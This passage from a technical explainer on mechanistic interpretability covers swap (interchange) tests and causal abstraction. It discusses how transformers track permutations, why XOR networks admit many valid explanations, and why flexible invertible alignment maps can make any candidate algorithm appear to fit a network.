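Li and colleagues call the last two the associative and parity-associative algorithms. The tree comes from earlier theory. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proved that transformers can track a changing state with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues show that two-layer networks of the kind they study need a width that grows exponentially with sequence length, but deeper networks can avoid this by combining neighboring elements.

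The all-at-once method works for three objects because each permutation is a rotation (such as ABC to BCA), an exchange, or one followed by the other. The network can count the exchanges to get the parity. It can also add up the rotations, reversing the direction of any that come after an odd number of exchanges, and take the remainder after dividing by 3. No comparable shortcut is known for five objects, and complexity theorists generally expect that none exists.

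The parity-first algorithm is less fully specified. An earlier exchange reverses the effect of later rotations, so a network can't combine the non-parity parts of two pieces without using parity. Li and colleagues leave this combining step "deliberately vague" and suspect the models partly memorize it.

Depth is already evidence against the step-by-step algorithm. The main model in the study has 12 layers, so at one action per layer it could process only 13 actions, but the training sequences had 100. A tree algorithm needs only seven layers for 100 actions.

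### Which swaps should restore the answer

Li and colleagues use source and base inputs that differ only in the first action. At one layer, they replace the base's activations with the source's at every position up to some cutoff. The swap restores the source's answer if it changes the output to that answer.

They measure this with log-probabilities. Let D be the log-probability of the source's answer minus that of the base's answer. The score is

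$$\frac{D_{\text{after swap}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}}$$

which is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the source's answer.

The inputs differ only in the first action, so the swap has to include whichever position will pass that action's effect on to the final answer. Each algorithm moves this information along at a different rate. Suppose there are eight actions, one per position, and the model gives its final answer at position 8.

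In the step-by-step algorithm, the result of the first two actions is at position 2 after one layer, the result of the first three is at position 3 after two layers, and so on, so the swap has to reach one position further at each layer. In the tree, the result of the first two actions is at position 2 after one layer, that of the first four is at position 4 after two, and that of all eight is at position 8 after three, so the number of positions the swap has to include doubles at each layer. In the all-at-once algorithm, position 8 has the complete answer as soon as the computation is over, and from then on only a swap that includes position 8 can change the output.

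The table shows how many positions, counting from the start, the swap must cover. The counts are for the case where the all-at-once computation and the parity computation each take one layer.

| Layers completed | Step by step | All at once | Tree | Parity first, equal parity | Parity first, unequal parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
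| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### Equal and unequal parity

The last two columns differ because the two parts of the parity-first algorithm run at different speeds. If the source's and base's answers have equal parity, the swap only needs to replace the tree part, so the predictions match those for the plain tree. If the parities differ, the swap must also replace the parity, which position 8 already holds after one layer. The predictions for full restoration then match those for the all-at-once algorithm.

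We need both equal-parity and unequal-parity pairs to identify the parity-first algorithm. We can't distinguish it from a plain tree using only equal-parity pairs, or from all-at-once using only full restoration on unequal-parity pairs. A model that looks like a tree on equal-parity pairs and like all-at-once on unequal-parity pairs matches only the parity-first algorithm.

When the source and base differ in parity, a swap can also bring in the tree part without the parity. Suppose the network groups the six orders into three pairs, each with one even and one odd order: ABC with BAC, CAB with ACB, and BCA with CBA. Suppose also that the source's answer is BCA and the base's is ACB. If the swap brings in the source's pair but keeps the base's odd parity, the output should be CBA, which is not the answer to either input.

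This explains why Li and colleagues predict two levels of restoration when they average over both kinds of pair. Swaps that cover enough positions for the tree part but leave out the parity succeed on equal-parity pairs and fail on unequal ones, so they restore about 50% of answers. Swaps that also bring in the parity, because they either come before the model has computed it or include the last position, restore 100%.

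The 50% is only approximate. With five objects, 59 of the 119 other possible first actions have the same parity as the original, but with three objects only two of five do. The log-probability score can also give partial credit for a wrong answer. If a swap makes the source's and base's answers equally unlikely, as might happen when the model outputs CBA, D is about zero and the score is about a half.

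### The patterns in trained models

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions for each version of the task and used 90% of them for training. Most experiments began with Pythia-160M, a small open language model pretrained on general text. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, from pretrained weights and from scratch.

The swap patterns fell into two groups, one matching the tree and the other matching parity-first. Two training runs could end up in different groups even if they differed only in the order of the training examples. Neither the step-by-step nor the all-at-once pattern appeared.

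Separating the pairs by parity gave the predicted result. In tree-type models, equal and unequal pairs both showed the doubling pattern. In parity-first models, equal pairs also showed it, but unequal pairs roughly matched the all-at-once prediction, and the models computed parity around layers 3 to 5. When a swap brought in only the tree part, these models gave answers of the wrong parity, such as CBA in the example above. The patterns varied little across 200 pairs of three-object inputs.

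Probes divided the models into the same two groups. In both types of model, a probe could read the current order for much longer sequences at later layers. In parity-first models, parity became readable well before the full order did. By about layer 2, a probe for the order gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as we'd expect if parity were the only information about the answer in that layer. In tree-type models, a linear probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all.

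The two types of model also differed in their attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions. In each parity-first model that Li and colleagues analyzed, at least two early heads gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones at more than 80% of sequence lengths, which would be useful for counting odd actions. No head in the tree-type models showed this preference at more than about 6% of lengths.

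### Is a pattern across layers weaker evidence?

This test compares the overall shape of a chart with the shape an algorithm predicts, whereas IIA scores each swap separately. Li and colleagues describe these shapes as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a model to be running the algorithm.

One reason is that the base and source differ only in their first action, so the swaps can show where that action's effect is but reveal little about its form. A network that gathered the actions into lists of two, then four, then eight, and composed them only at the end would produce the same chart as the tree. The same problem came up with BERT, where swapping a whole subspace couldn't distinguish a relation between two words from the words themselves. The probes are evidence against this list-building method because they find the composed order at intermediate layers, but they can't show that the model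 uses it.

A stricter test would use a source that differs from the base in several places and swap one position at a time. In this example, F exchanges the first two objects, L exchanges the last two, and N does nothing. The base is F, F, L, F, which ends in CAB, and the source is N, L, F, F, which ends in ACB. The table shows what should happen if we swap only position 4 after one layer, again assuming that the fast computations take one layer and that the orders pair up as before.

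| Algorithm | What position 4 brings from the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| step by step | the fourth action, F | CAB |
| all at once | the final order | ACB |
| tree | the last two actions combined, which cancel out | ABC |
| parity first | the same, with odd parity | BAC |

A single swap distinguishes all four candidate algorithms, and two of the predicted outputs are not the correct answer to either input. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a wrong algorithm would rarely predict the right one by chance.

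The pattern test has an advantage over DAS, though. It swaps whole activations at positions the algorithm specifies, so it has no learned rotation that could be fitted to a candidate. The wrong-parity answers are also closer to a match on individual swaps, because the parity-first algorithm predicts something about the output as well as where the effect should appear.

The swaps are good evidence about how information travels through these models and weaker evidence about the form it takes.

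### Longer sequences

Both types of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and their accuracy fell steeply after that. Li and colleagues recorded the sequence length at which accuracy dropped below 98%, separately for the exact order and its parity. The two lengths were equal in tree-type models, but in parity-first models, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the order did.

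The two groups therefore make different errors at lengths outside the training range. At some of these lengths, a parity-first model often gets the order wrong but its parity right, while a tree-type model's accuracy on both falls together. This fits the internal evidence, since only the parity-first model computes parity separately.

Tree-type models also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. In the clearest example, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. After training on the first 25 actions, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that learned the tree could already handle 50 actions. The other three had learned parity-first. Five models are too few to say how large the difference usually is.

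Even the tree-type models had not learned a general method. A 12-layer tree could in principle cover 4,096 actions, but their accuracy fell on sequences only slightly longer than those in training. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They characterize the tasks that transformers can extend to longer inputs, which exclude every task built on a non-trivial finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Permutations form such a group, and so do even and odd under addition. On this account, both types of model should eventually fail as sequences get longer, and so should the parity computation.

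Combining actions in a tree doesn't in itself prevent a model from handling longer sequences. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tested a model with this kind of combining built into its architecture. After training on five-object sequences of 4 to 18 actions, the model had a very low error rate on much longer ones, in tests that went up to 180 actions.

### Steering training toward one algorithm

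Li and colleagues classified each model by its accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, then counted how many had learned each algorithm. They did not run the full set of swaps on every model, so the counts depend on the link between accuracy and internal pattern holding in all of them.

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models usually learned the tree algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-first algorithm if they had not. Model size made little difference.

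During training, tree-type models improved on parity and order together. Parity-first models learned parity for the whole sequence before they became accurate on the order, and they tended to take longer overall. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li says that models that use a heuristic early in training "build these tricks into their mechanisms".

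This suggests that early training could change which algorithm a model learns, and Li and colleagues found that it did. When they first trained models to predict only parity, the models went on to learn parity-first, including pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the tree. New models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents, where some permutations tended to occur together, always learned the tree. Training models to predict random permutations didn't change how often they learned each algorithm, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

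The preference also depends on how the task is worded. With instructions such as "rotate the last item to the front", the usual result for Pythia was reversed. The pretrained model looked like a parity-first model, and one trained on the task from scratch looked more like a tree. This may be because, with three objects, every exchange is odd and every rotation is even, so a model that has already learned the words can get the parity by counting exchanges.

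### Predicting failures in larger models

Li and colleagues trained small models specifically for this task, and they leave open whether models use the same algorithms elsewhere. Two studies of how models track the contents of boxes suggest that larger language models often use different algorithms.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the two boxes then exchange contents. A model asked what Box R now contains could arrive at "sock" in two ways. It could update its record of both boxes immediately after the exchange, or it could keep the original record and look up what was in Box S when asked about Box R.

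The swaps supported the lookup, because information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated representation of the box. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg also replaced the attention pattern of a few heads with the pattern from a prompt whose answer was the first object listed. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control where the second prompt had new objects but the same layout, the score for the new object rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore seem to select a position in the text rather than a particular object.

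Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used what they found inside models to predict new errors. Their prompts included instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". In the standard dataset, no object is in two boxes at once, so a model can ignore the box number and treat the jar as gone from everywhere. This gives the same correct answer on every prompt as removing the jar only from Box 2.

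Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks removed objects. Erasing this mark at the word for the object brought the object back into the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. They inferred that the model removes the object from every box, and wrote three kinds of prompt on which removing it everywhere would give a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

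| New prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| remove an object from one of two boxes that contain it | 56% | 27% |
| remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The prediction held for CodeLlama in all three cases but failed almost completely for Llama in the third case. Erasing the mark corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two cases. In the third case, it corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's errors, probably because the model also has to determine which instruction came later.

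## XOR networks searched for every possible algorithm

When a candidate algorithm passes a swap test, a rival nobody thought of might pass too. Wu and colleagues tried four candidates on Alpaca, and Feucht and colleagues compared two on Llama. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks small enough for them to list the possible algorithms and try each one in every possible place.

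Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Each variable of a candidate algorithm gets its own group of whole neurons, with no learned rotation, so the results don't depend on the highly flexible maps that let Sutter and colleagues fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

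### Two ways to compute XOR

1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b): at least one input is true, but not both.
2. (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a): a alone is true, or b alone is.

The table gives the value of each intermediate variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Input (a, b) | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
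| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), the correct output for both is 0. If the swapped part carries "a OR b", the source supplies a 1. The base still supplies a 1 for "NOT (a AND b)", so the output becomes 1. If the swapped part carries "a AND NOT b", the source supplies a 0, the same value the base had, so the output stays at 0.

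These two hypotheses about the part predict different results for six of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so no single part of a network can pass perfectly for both.

### How one network can pass for both

Two different parts can each pass, though. Suppose the first hidden layer holds three quantities: "a OR b", "NOT (a AND b)" and a copy of a. The second layer computes two more from them. One is true when all three are true, which happens only on the input (1, 0), so it computes "a AND NOT b". The other is true when the first two are true and the copy of a is false, which happens only on (0, 1), so it computes "b AND NOT a". The output is true if either is true.

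We now repeat the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 0). Swapping "a OR b" in the first layer makes the first two quantities true while the copy of a stays false, so the output becomes 1, as the first algorithm predicts. Swapping "a AND NOT b" in the second layer leaves the output at 0, as the second algorithm predicts. For both algorithms, every other swap also produces the predicted output, even when we swap both of an algorithm's variables at once.

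The two algorithms are compatible in this network because both are coarser versions of a longer algorithm that computes all five quantities. Dropping the copy of a and the second layer gives the first algorithm, and dropping the first layer gives the second algorithm. Méloux and colleagues would still call them incompatible, because they treat two explanations as conflicting whenever they have the same purpose and the same kind of simplification but differ in algorithm or location. Their counts may therefore include pairs of explanations that are both true.

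### How many explanations they found

For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested only the two algorithms above. They found 159 "perfect minimal mappings" (alignments with an IIA of 1, not counting redundant variants), including some for each algorithm.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still give every right answer when everything else is removed. The same network contained 85 of these. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

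There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activation is a number, and the researcher has to choose a cutoff between "false" and "true". A neuron with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. These readings only have to fit the activations on normal runs of the circuit, so they are evidence about that way of interpreting circuits, but not about swap tests.

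The researchers repeated both searches on many networks trained on simple logic gates. The table gives the median number of explanations, excluding networks where a search found none.

| Search | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| algorithm first, tested with swaps | 8 | 3,700 |
| circuit first, then a reading | 38 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

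The swap figures combine the number of algorithms that fit a network with the number of places where each one fits. With three neurons per hidden layer, an average of 2.7 algorithms fit each network, with about 2.8 alignments for each algorithm. A wider layer has many more groups of neurons to choose from, so the total could rise steeply even if the number of algorithms hardly changed.

An appendix shows how similar the surviving algorithms can be. For another XOR network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and NOT in up to three levels, and only four passed. All four begin with "a OR b" and "a AND b" or their negations. None uses "a AND NOT b", so the swaps ruled out the second algorithm here. Two of the four are the same computation, because one turns into the other if we exchange the labels "true" and "false" on both intermediate variables. There is therefore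 stronger evidence for multiple locations than for multiple algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on one to six gates in parallel, all with three neurons per hidden layer. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates increased to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected the drop because a network trained on more gates has fewer neurons available for each one.

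*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, found a related pattern for circuits. Wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks led to more redundant ones. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Large language models do many tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they also have many neurons, which should increase it. We can't tell from these small networks which effect is larger.

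### Swapping one variable at a time

Méloux and colleagues calculate IIA separately for each variable, so they never swap two variables together. If we swap both variables of an XOR algorithm from the same source, the algorithm returns the source's answer, as in the equality task. In the network, only the neurons that the alignment leaves out keep their values from the base, so a joint swap tests whether those neurons affect the answer.

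The appendix gives an example in a network whose first hidden layer has three neurons, n₁, n₂ and n₃. Two of the alignments listed for the first algorithm pair "NOT (a AND b)" with n₂, but one pairs "a OR b" with n₁ and the other with n₃.

Suppose the base is (0, 0), and we swap in n₁'s value from (1, 0). The alignment that uses n₁ predicts an output of 1. If that alignment has a perfect score, the network must output 1 when n₁ has its value for (1, 0) and the other two neurons have their values for (0, 0).

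We get the same activations if we start from (1, 0) and swap in n₂ and n₃ from (0, 0). Under the alignment that uses n₃, this replaces both variables with their values for (0, 0), so the prediction is 0. But the network outputs 1, so this alignment fails. Exchanging n₁ and n₃ in this argument shows that the other alignment fails too. So if both alignments pass every single swap, each fails at least one joint swap.

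The list is also inconsistent. A longer formula on it, NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) AND (a OR b), has an alignment that pairs n₁ with "NOT (a OR b)" and n₃ with the final "a OR b". This alignment predicts 0 for the same swap of n₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 0), because the final "a OR b" is still false. The network can't output both 0 and 1 from the same activations, so these alignments can't all have an IIA of 1 as the paper defines it. The software may have measured something slightly different, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The conclusion that more than one algorithm can fit a network doesn't depend on those counts, because the five-quantity network above passes for two algorithms by construction.

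Joint swaps can shrink the set of explanations that get every answer right, but they can't add to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for new tests in general, as long as at least one explanation gets every answer right.

Its example is a network in which two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Removing either neuron leaves every answer correct, so A alone, B alone, and the two together all count as perfect circuits. If a swap sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same swap on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the full circuit as the only explanation. Single swaps were enough here, but the researchers already knew which two pathways to separate.

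### Neurons that the explanation leaves out

One reply to the XOR results is that high IIA alone was never enough for causal abstraction, which also requires agreement on the intermediate variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies that requirement to interventions on any set of the algorithm's variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) similarly defines a form of abstraction based on swapping several separate groups of variables together.

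This answers the objection about single swaps, but the algorithm may still leave some neurons out. Méloux and colleagues wrote in 2025 that causal abstraction requires an account of all the low-level states. In a later paper, however, they state that the standard definition allows some to be left out.

That later paper, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), proposes a stricter measure. The researchers built ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, then created mismatches by altering either the system or the explanation. They tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the valid explanations from the invalid ones. Only causal measures did so reliably, and only if they included interventions on the parts that the explanation left out, to check that those parts made no difference. The paper's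 own measure, the causal abstraction error, passed every test and could settle on a stable value after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

This is good evidence that testing the leftover parts catches mistakes. But the benchmark only compares a correct explanation with a broken one, and doesn't measure how many other explanations also pass.

A strict version of the rule could also reject coarser descriptions that are true. In the five-quantity network, each of the two short algorithms leaves out a whole hidden layer. Intervening on that layer changes the output in ways the algorithm doesn't predict, so both short algorithms fail and the longer one passes, which may leave a single explanation.

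### Only four possible inputs

XOR networks are also unusually easy to explain wrongly, because they have only four possible inputs and a true-or-false output, which gives a wrong alignment few chances to fail. For example, a part that carries "a OR b" matches the predictions for "a AND NOT b" on 10 of the 16 possible swaps.

More varied inputs can expose a wrong explanation. The blog post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model whose output depends only on the first of its two inputs. An algorithm that uses the second input instead still passes as a causal abstraction if the two inputs are always equal, but it fails once they can differ. A commenter suggests that such explanations should state the inputs for which they hold.

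That remedy isn't available for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training, but this only produced noisy versions of the same four cases, and it made no significant difference to the number of algorithms or alignments.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers they found 3,209 circuits that worked on the activations those layers receive from real images. This suggests that richer data doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. But the part they searched had only three neurons per layer, and they didn't test any algorithms with swaps.

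### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. They compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The comparison fits the five-quantity network, where both algorithms correctly predict every swap of their own variables, but not the two alignments from the appendix, which make opposite predictions for the same activations. An engineer who relied on the wrong alignment could change the network's answer while expecting it to stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and got different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. So this reply works only when the explanations agree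 about the interventions someone plans to make.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that knowing which algorithm a network really runs requires evidence that rules out the others. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help. In the example with neurons A and B, the two smallest circuits that pass the removal test are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler.

The remaining reply is that tiny networks may not be typical. For circuits, later work has mostly gone against it:

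- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits were still not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained language models, and also found that more than one group could be sufficient.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. A large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same result.

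All three studies examine which parts of a network are enough to produce its behavior, but two separate circuits could run the same algorithm, like two copies of one program. It is much less clear whether large models also fit many different algorithms, because nobody can list every candidate for a network of that size.

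## Hierarchical equality when any mapping is allowed

The XOR networks fitted several algorithms even though each variable had to be a group of whole neurons. DAS also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly. If we allow all such maps, a perfect IIA is no evidence for one algorithm over another.

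### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

1. Someone could write out the possible inputs as a list, even if the list never ended.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network, with a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
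5. The network answers every input correctly.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. The equality network doesn't strictly meet it, because its objects are lists of real numbers, although a computer can represent only finitely many real numbers. The third assumption can fail in language models, because some can't produce certain words whatever their activations are, but this seems to be rare.

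The second assumption is that no layer loses any information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets this assumption if it computes with unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through the trained equality network and found no two with the same activations in any of ten repeats.

If a network discards information, some algorithms can still be tested even when any map is allowed. For example, no function can recover y + z from a hidden layer that holds only x + y and z, so an algorithm that adds y and z first, then x, fails the test.

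### How the proof works

The proof builds the map one layer at a time, and each layer's map works like an enormous lookup table. Suppose the candidate algorithm for the equality task has one intermediate variable. The map re-expresses the layer in new coordinates, one of which stands for that variable. We give every input its own number, and the map puts that number in every coordinate. In a layer with two coordinates, if (A, A, B, B) is input 17 and (C, C, D, E) is input 42, normal runs on these inputs give (17, 17) and (42, 42), respectively.

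If the first input is the base and the second is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No normal run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it maps back to. The pair identifies both inputs, so we can look up what the candidate predicts for this swap. The prediction is "true" if the candidate is left equality and "false" if it is the first object. In each case, we choose activations from which the rest of the network gives the predicted answer. Both choices are possible without changing the network's weights.

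We have to do this for every swap without reusing any activations, since otherwise the map would not be invertible. If we can list the inputs, we can also list the swaps, and we never run out of activations because they are real numbers, and each answer has more suitable ones than any list could hold.

A map built like this gives no information about how the network gets its answers. The map identifies the inputs and the candidate algorithm determines the output, so the network only has to be capable of producing that output. The theorem still needs the fifth assumption because swapping an input into itself changes nothing, so the map cannot correct a wrong answer in that case.

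### Flexible maps on the equality network

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on hierarchical equality with three kinds of map. The simplest left the neurons unchanged and searched for the best groups. The second was a rotation, as in DAS. The third was a RevNet, a reversible neural network that splits the activations into two halves and repeatedly adds to one half a learned function of the other. We can undo each step by subtracting what it added, so the whole map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are.

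With rotations, the scores for the two equalities fell sharply by the third layer, much as they had in 2023, but with a ten-layer RevNet they were close to perfect in every layer. The fall in the original experiment therefore shows only that no rotation could isolate the equalities in the later layers, not that those layers had lost them.

On an untrained network, the most complex map reached more than 80% IIA, whereas rotations had stayed at chance in the original control, which used small networks. The test used 10,000 swaps with newly drawn objects, so the map can't have reached this score just by memorizing its training examples. The map had probably learned to compare the objects itself, since the untrained network had not. As the network was trained, simpler maps reached higher scores.

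The third candidate, which carries the first object forward, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect or nearly perfect map should exist here too. When Sutter and colleagues trained a RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it matched more than 99% of them, but when they trained it on the usual 1.28 million, it matched at most 55% of its training swaps. They conclude that the RevNet was too small to represent the map the proof describes.

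The network also makes this candidate harder to fit. Sutter and colleagues measured how far apart different inputs are in each layer. At the input, the closest pair that agreed on both equalities was about half as far apart as the closest pair that didn't. By the third layer, it was about 1/45 as far apart. That layer still contains a trace of which objects were in the input, but inputs that differ only in their objects are now much closer together. So the original conclusion, that this network carries forward the equalities and not the first object, still holds in practice with these flexible maps.

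The choice of map made more difference for two algorithms that were both plausible. Sutter and colleagues trained another network on six objects in three pairs. The variables p, q and r record whether each pair matches. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", and answers "true" if either holds. The other computes q and "p or r", and answers "true" if both hold. By the distributive law of logic, the two algorithms always give the same answer.

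With rotations, the second candidate scored higher, and in later layers the first fell to nearly 50%. With large RevNets, both were almost perfect in every layer. When the researchers varied the RevNet's width, even a narrow one was nearly perfect for the first candidate, but no width they tried was enough for the second candidate in the second layer. A researcher could therefore prefer either algorithm, or neither, depending on the map. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may begin with a simple encoding of the first algorithm and later store it in a form that only a nonlinear map can detect.

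### Indirect object identification

The other main experiment tested language models on indirect object identification, a task where the prompt introduces two people and one gives something to the other. For example, if the prompt says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana".

The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In the mango prompt, the order is ABBA (Juana, Kristi, Kristi, and then Juana as the answer), so the algorithm picks the first name. If the last sentence began with Juana instead, the order would be ABAB and the algorithm would pick the second name. If the source is a prompt about Omar and Lena that ends "Omar gave it to", its order is ABAB, and swapping that order into the mango prompt should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

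Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the mapped coordinates in a middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a RevNet as the map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with all four before any training. After training, it aligned less well with the two smaller models, perhaps because each model's activations had become so similar to one another that the map could no longer extract the necessary information.

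In these untrained models, IIA was far higher than accuracy. When the source and base have the same pattern, the algorithm predicts the correct answer to the base. An untrained model can't reliably give that answer on its own, but it did when the swap used the map, so the map must have been supplying the solution.

The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, so its score does not show when the model learned. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations reached near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

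The results were mostly the same for five other training runs of that model. In one, the model never learned the task. In another, it learned the task, but the researchers couldn't find a good alignment even with a RevNet, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

### What happened with new names

In the main experiment, the map's training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in the two sets. The map for the untrained model failed. For the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect on the new names, and a rotation scored reasonably well.

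Using new names therefore made it possible again to distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. An untrained model has no general way of handling names, so the map must learn what to do with each one separately. A trained model already treats new names like familiar ones, and a map can use that. Transfer to new prompts also separated trained from untrained models in the Alpaca study.

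But this test doesn't yet show which algorithm the trained model uses, because Sutter and colleagues tried only one candidate on this task. A rival might also align perfectly on new names, given an equally flexible map. Success on new inputs also isn't always enough. In the equality experiment, every test object was new, and the untrained network still scored over 80%. A map can learn a general way to check whether two lists of numbers are equal, but it can't use the random activations that an untrained model produces for "Juana" to work out those for "Omar".

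### Two circuits and a translation

The theorem relies on maps that no one would want to use. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give a much smaller example with a simple map, and whether to accept that map is less obvious.

The example is a version of hierarchical equality in which each of the four objects is just 0 or 1. Write [p = q] for the value that is 1 if p and q are equal and 0 if they differ. The first circuit, M, makes two comparisons and then compares the results:

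$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The second circuit, M*, also works out whether the left pair matches, but it doesn't use the result. It computes the answer directly from all four inputs:

$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2$$

Both circuits are correct on all 16 inputs, but an ordinary swap distinguishes them. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and the source be (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the right pair matches. Swapping B₁ in M changes the output from 1 to 0, while swapping D₁ in M* leaves it at 1 because nothing depends on D₁.

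However, we can translate the states of M* into states of M with the rule

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row on the left has exactly one partner on the right, so the rule is invertible and can serve as an alignment map. We repeat the swap through this map. The base has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, which translates to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1. Taking B₁ from the source changes this to B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. This translates back to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0 by the last row of the table, so M* now outputs 0, as M does. The outputs also match for every other swap, so M qualifies as an abstraction of M*.

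The map achieves this by changing D₂, which is the answer itself. The next table shows what each intervention on M becomes in M*.

| Intervention on M | Equivalent change to M* |
|---|---|
| set B₁ to 1 | set D₁ to 1 and make D₂ compute whether A₃ and A₄ are equal |
| set B₁ to 0 | set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ compute whether A₃ and A₄ differ |
| set B₂ to 1 | make D₂ copy D₁ |
| set B₂ to 0 | make D₂ the opposite of D₁ |

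These changes replace D₂'s function with a new one rather than fixing D₂ at a value. In the last two rows, they also make D₂ depend on a variable it did not depend on before.

### One algorithm or two?

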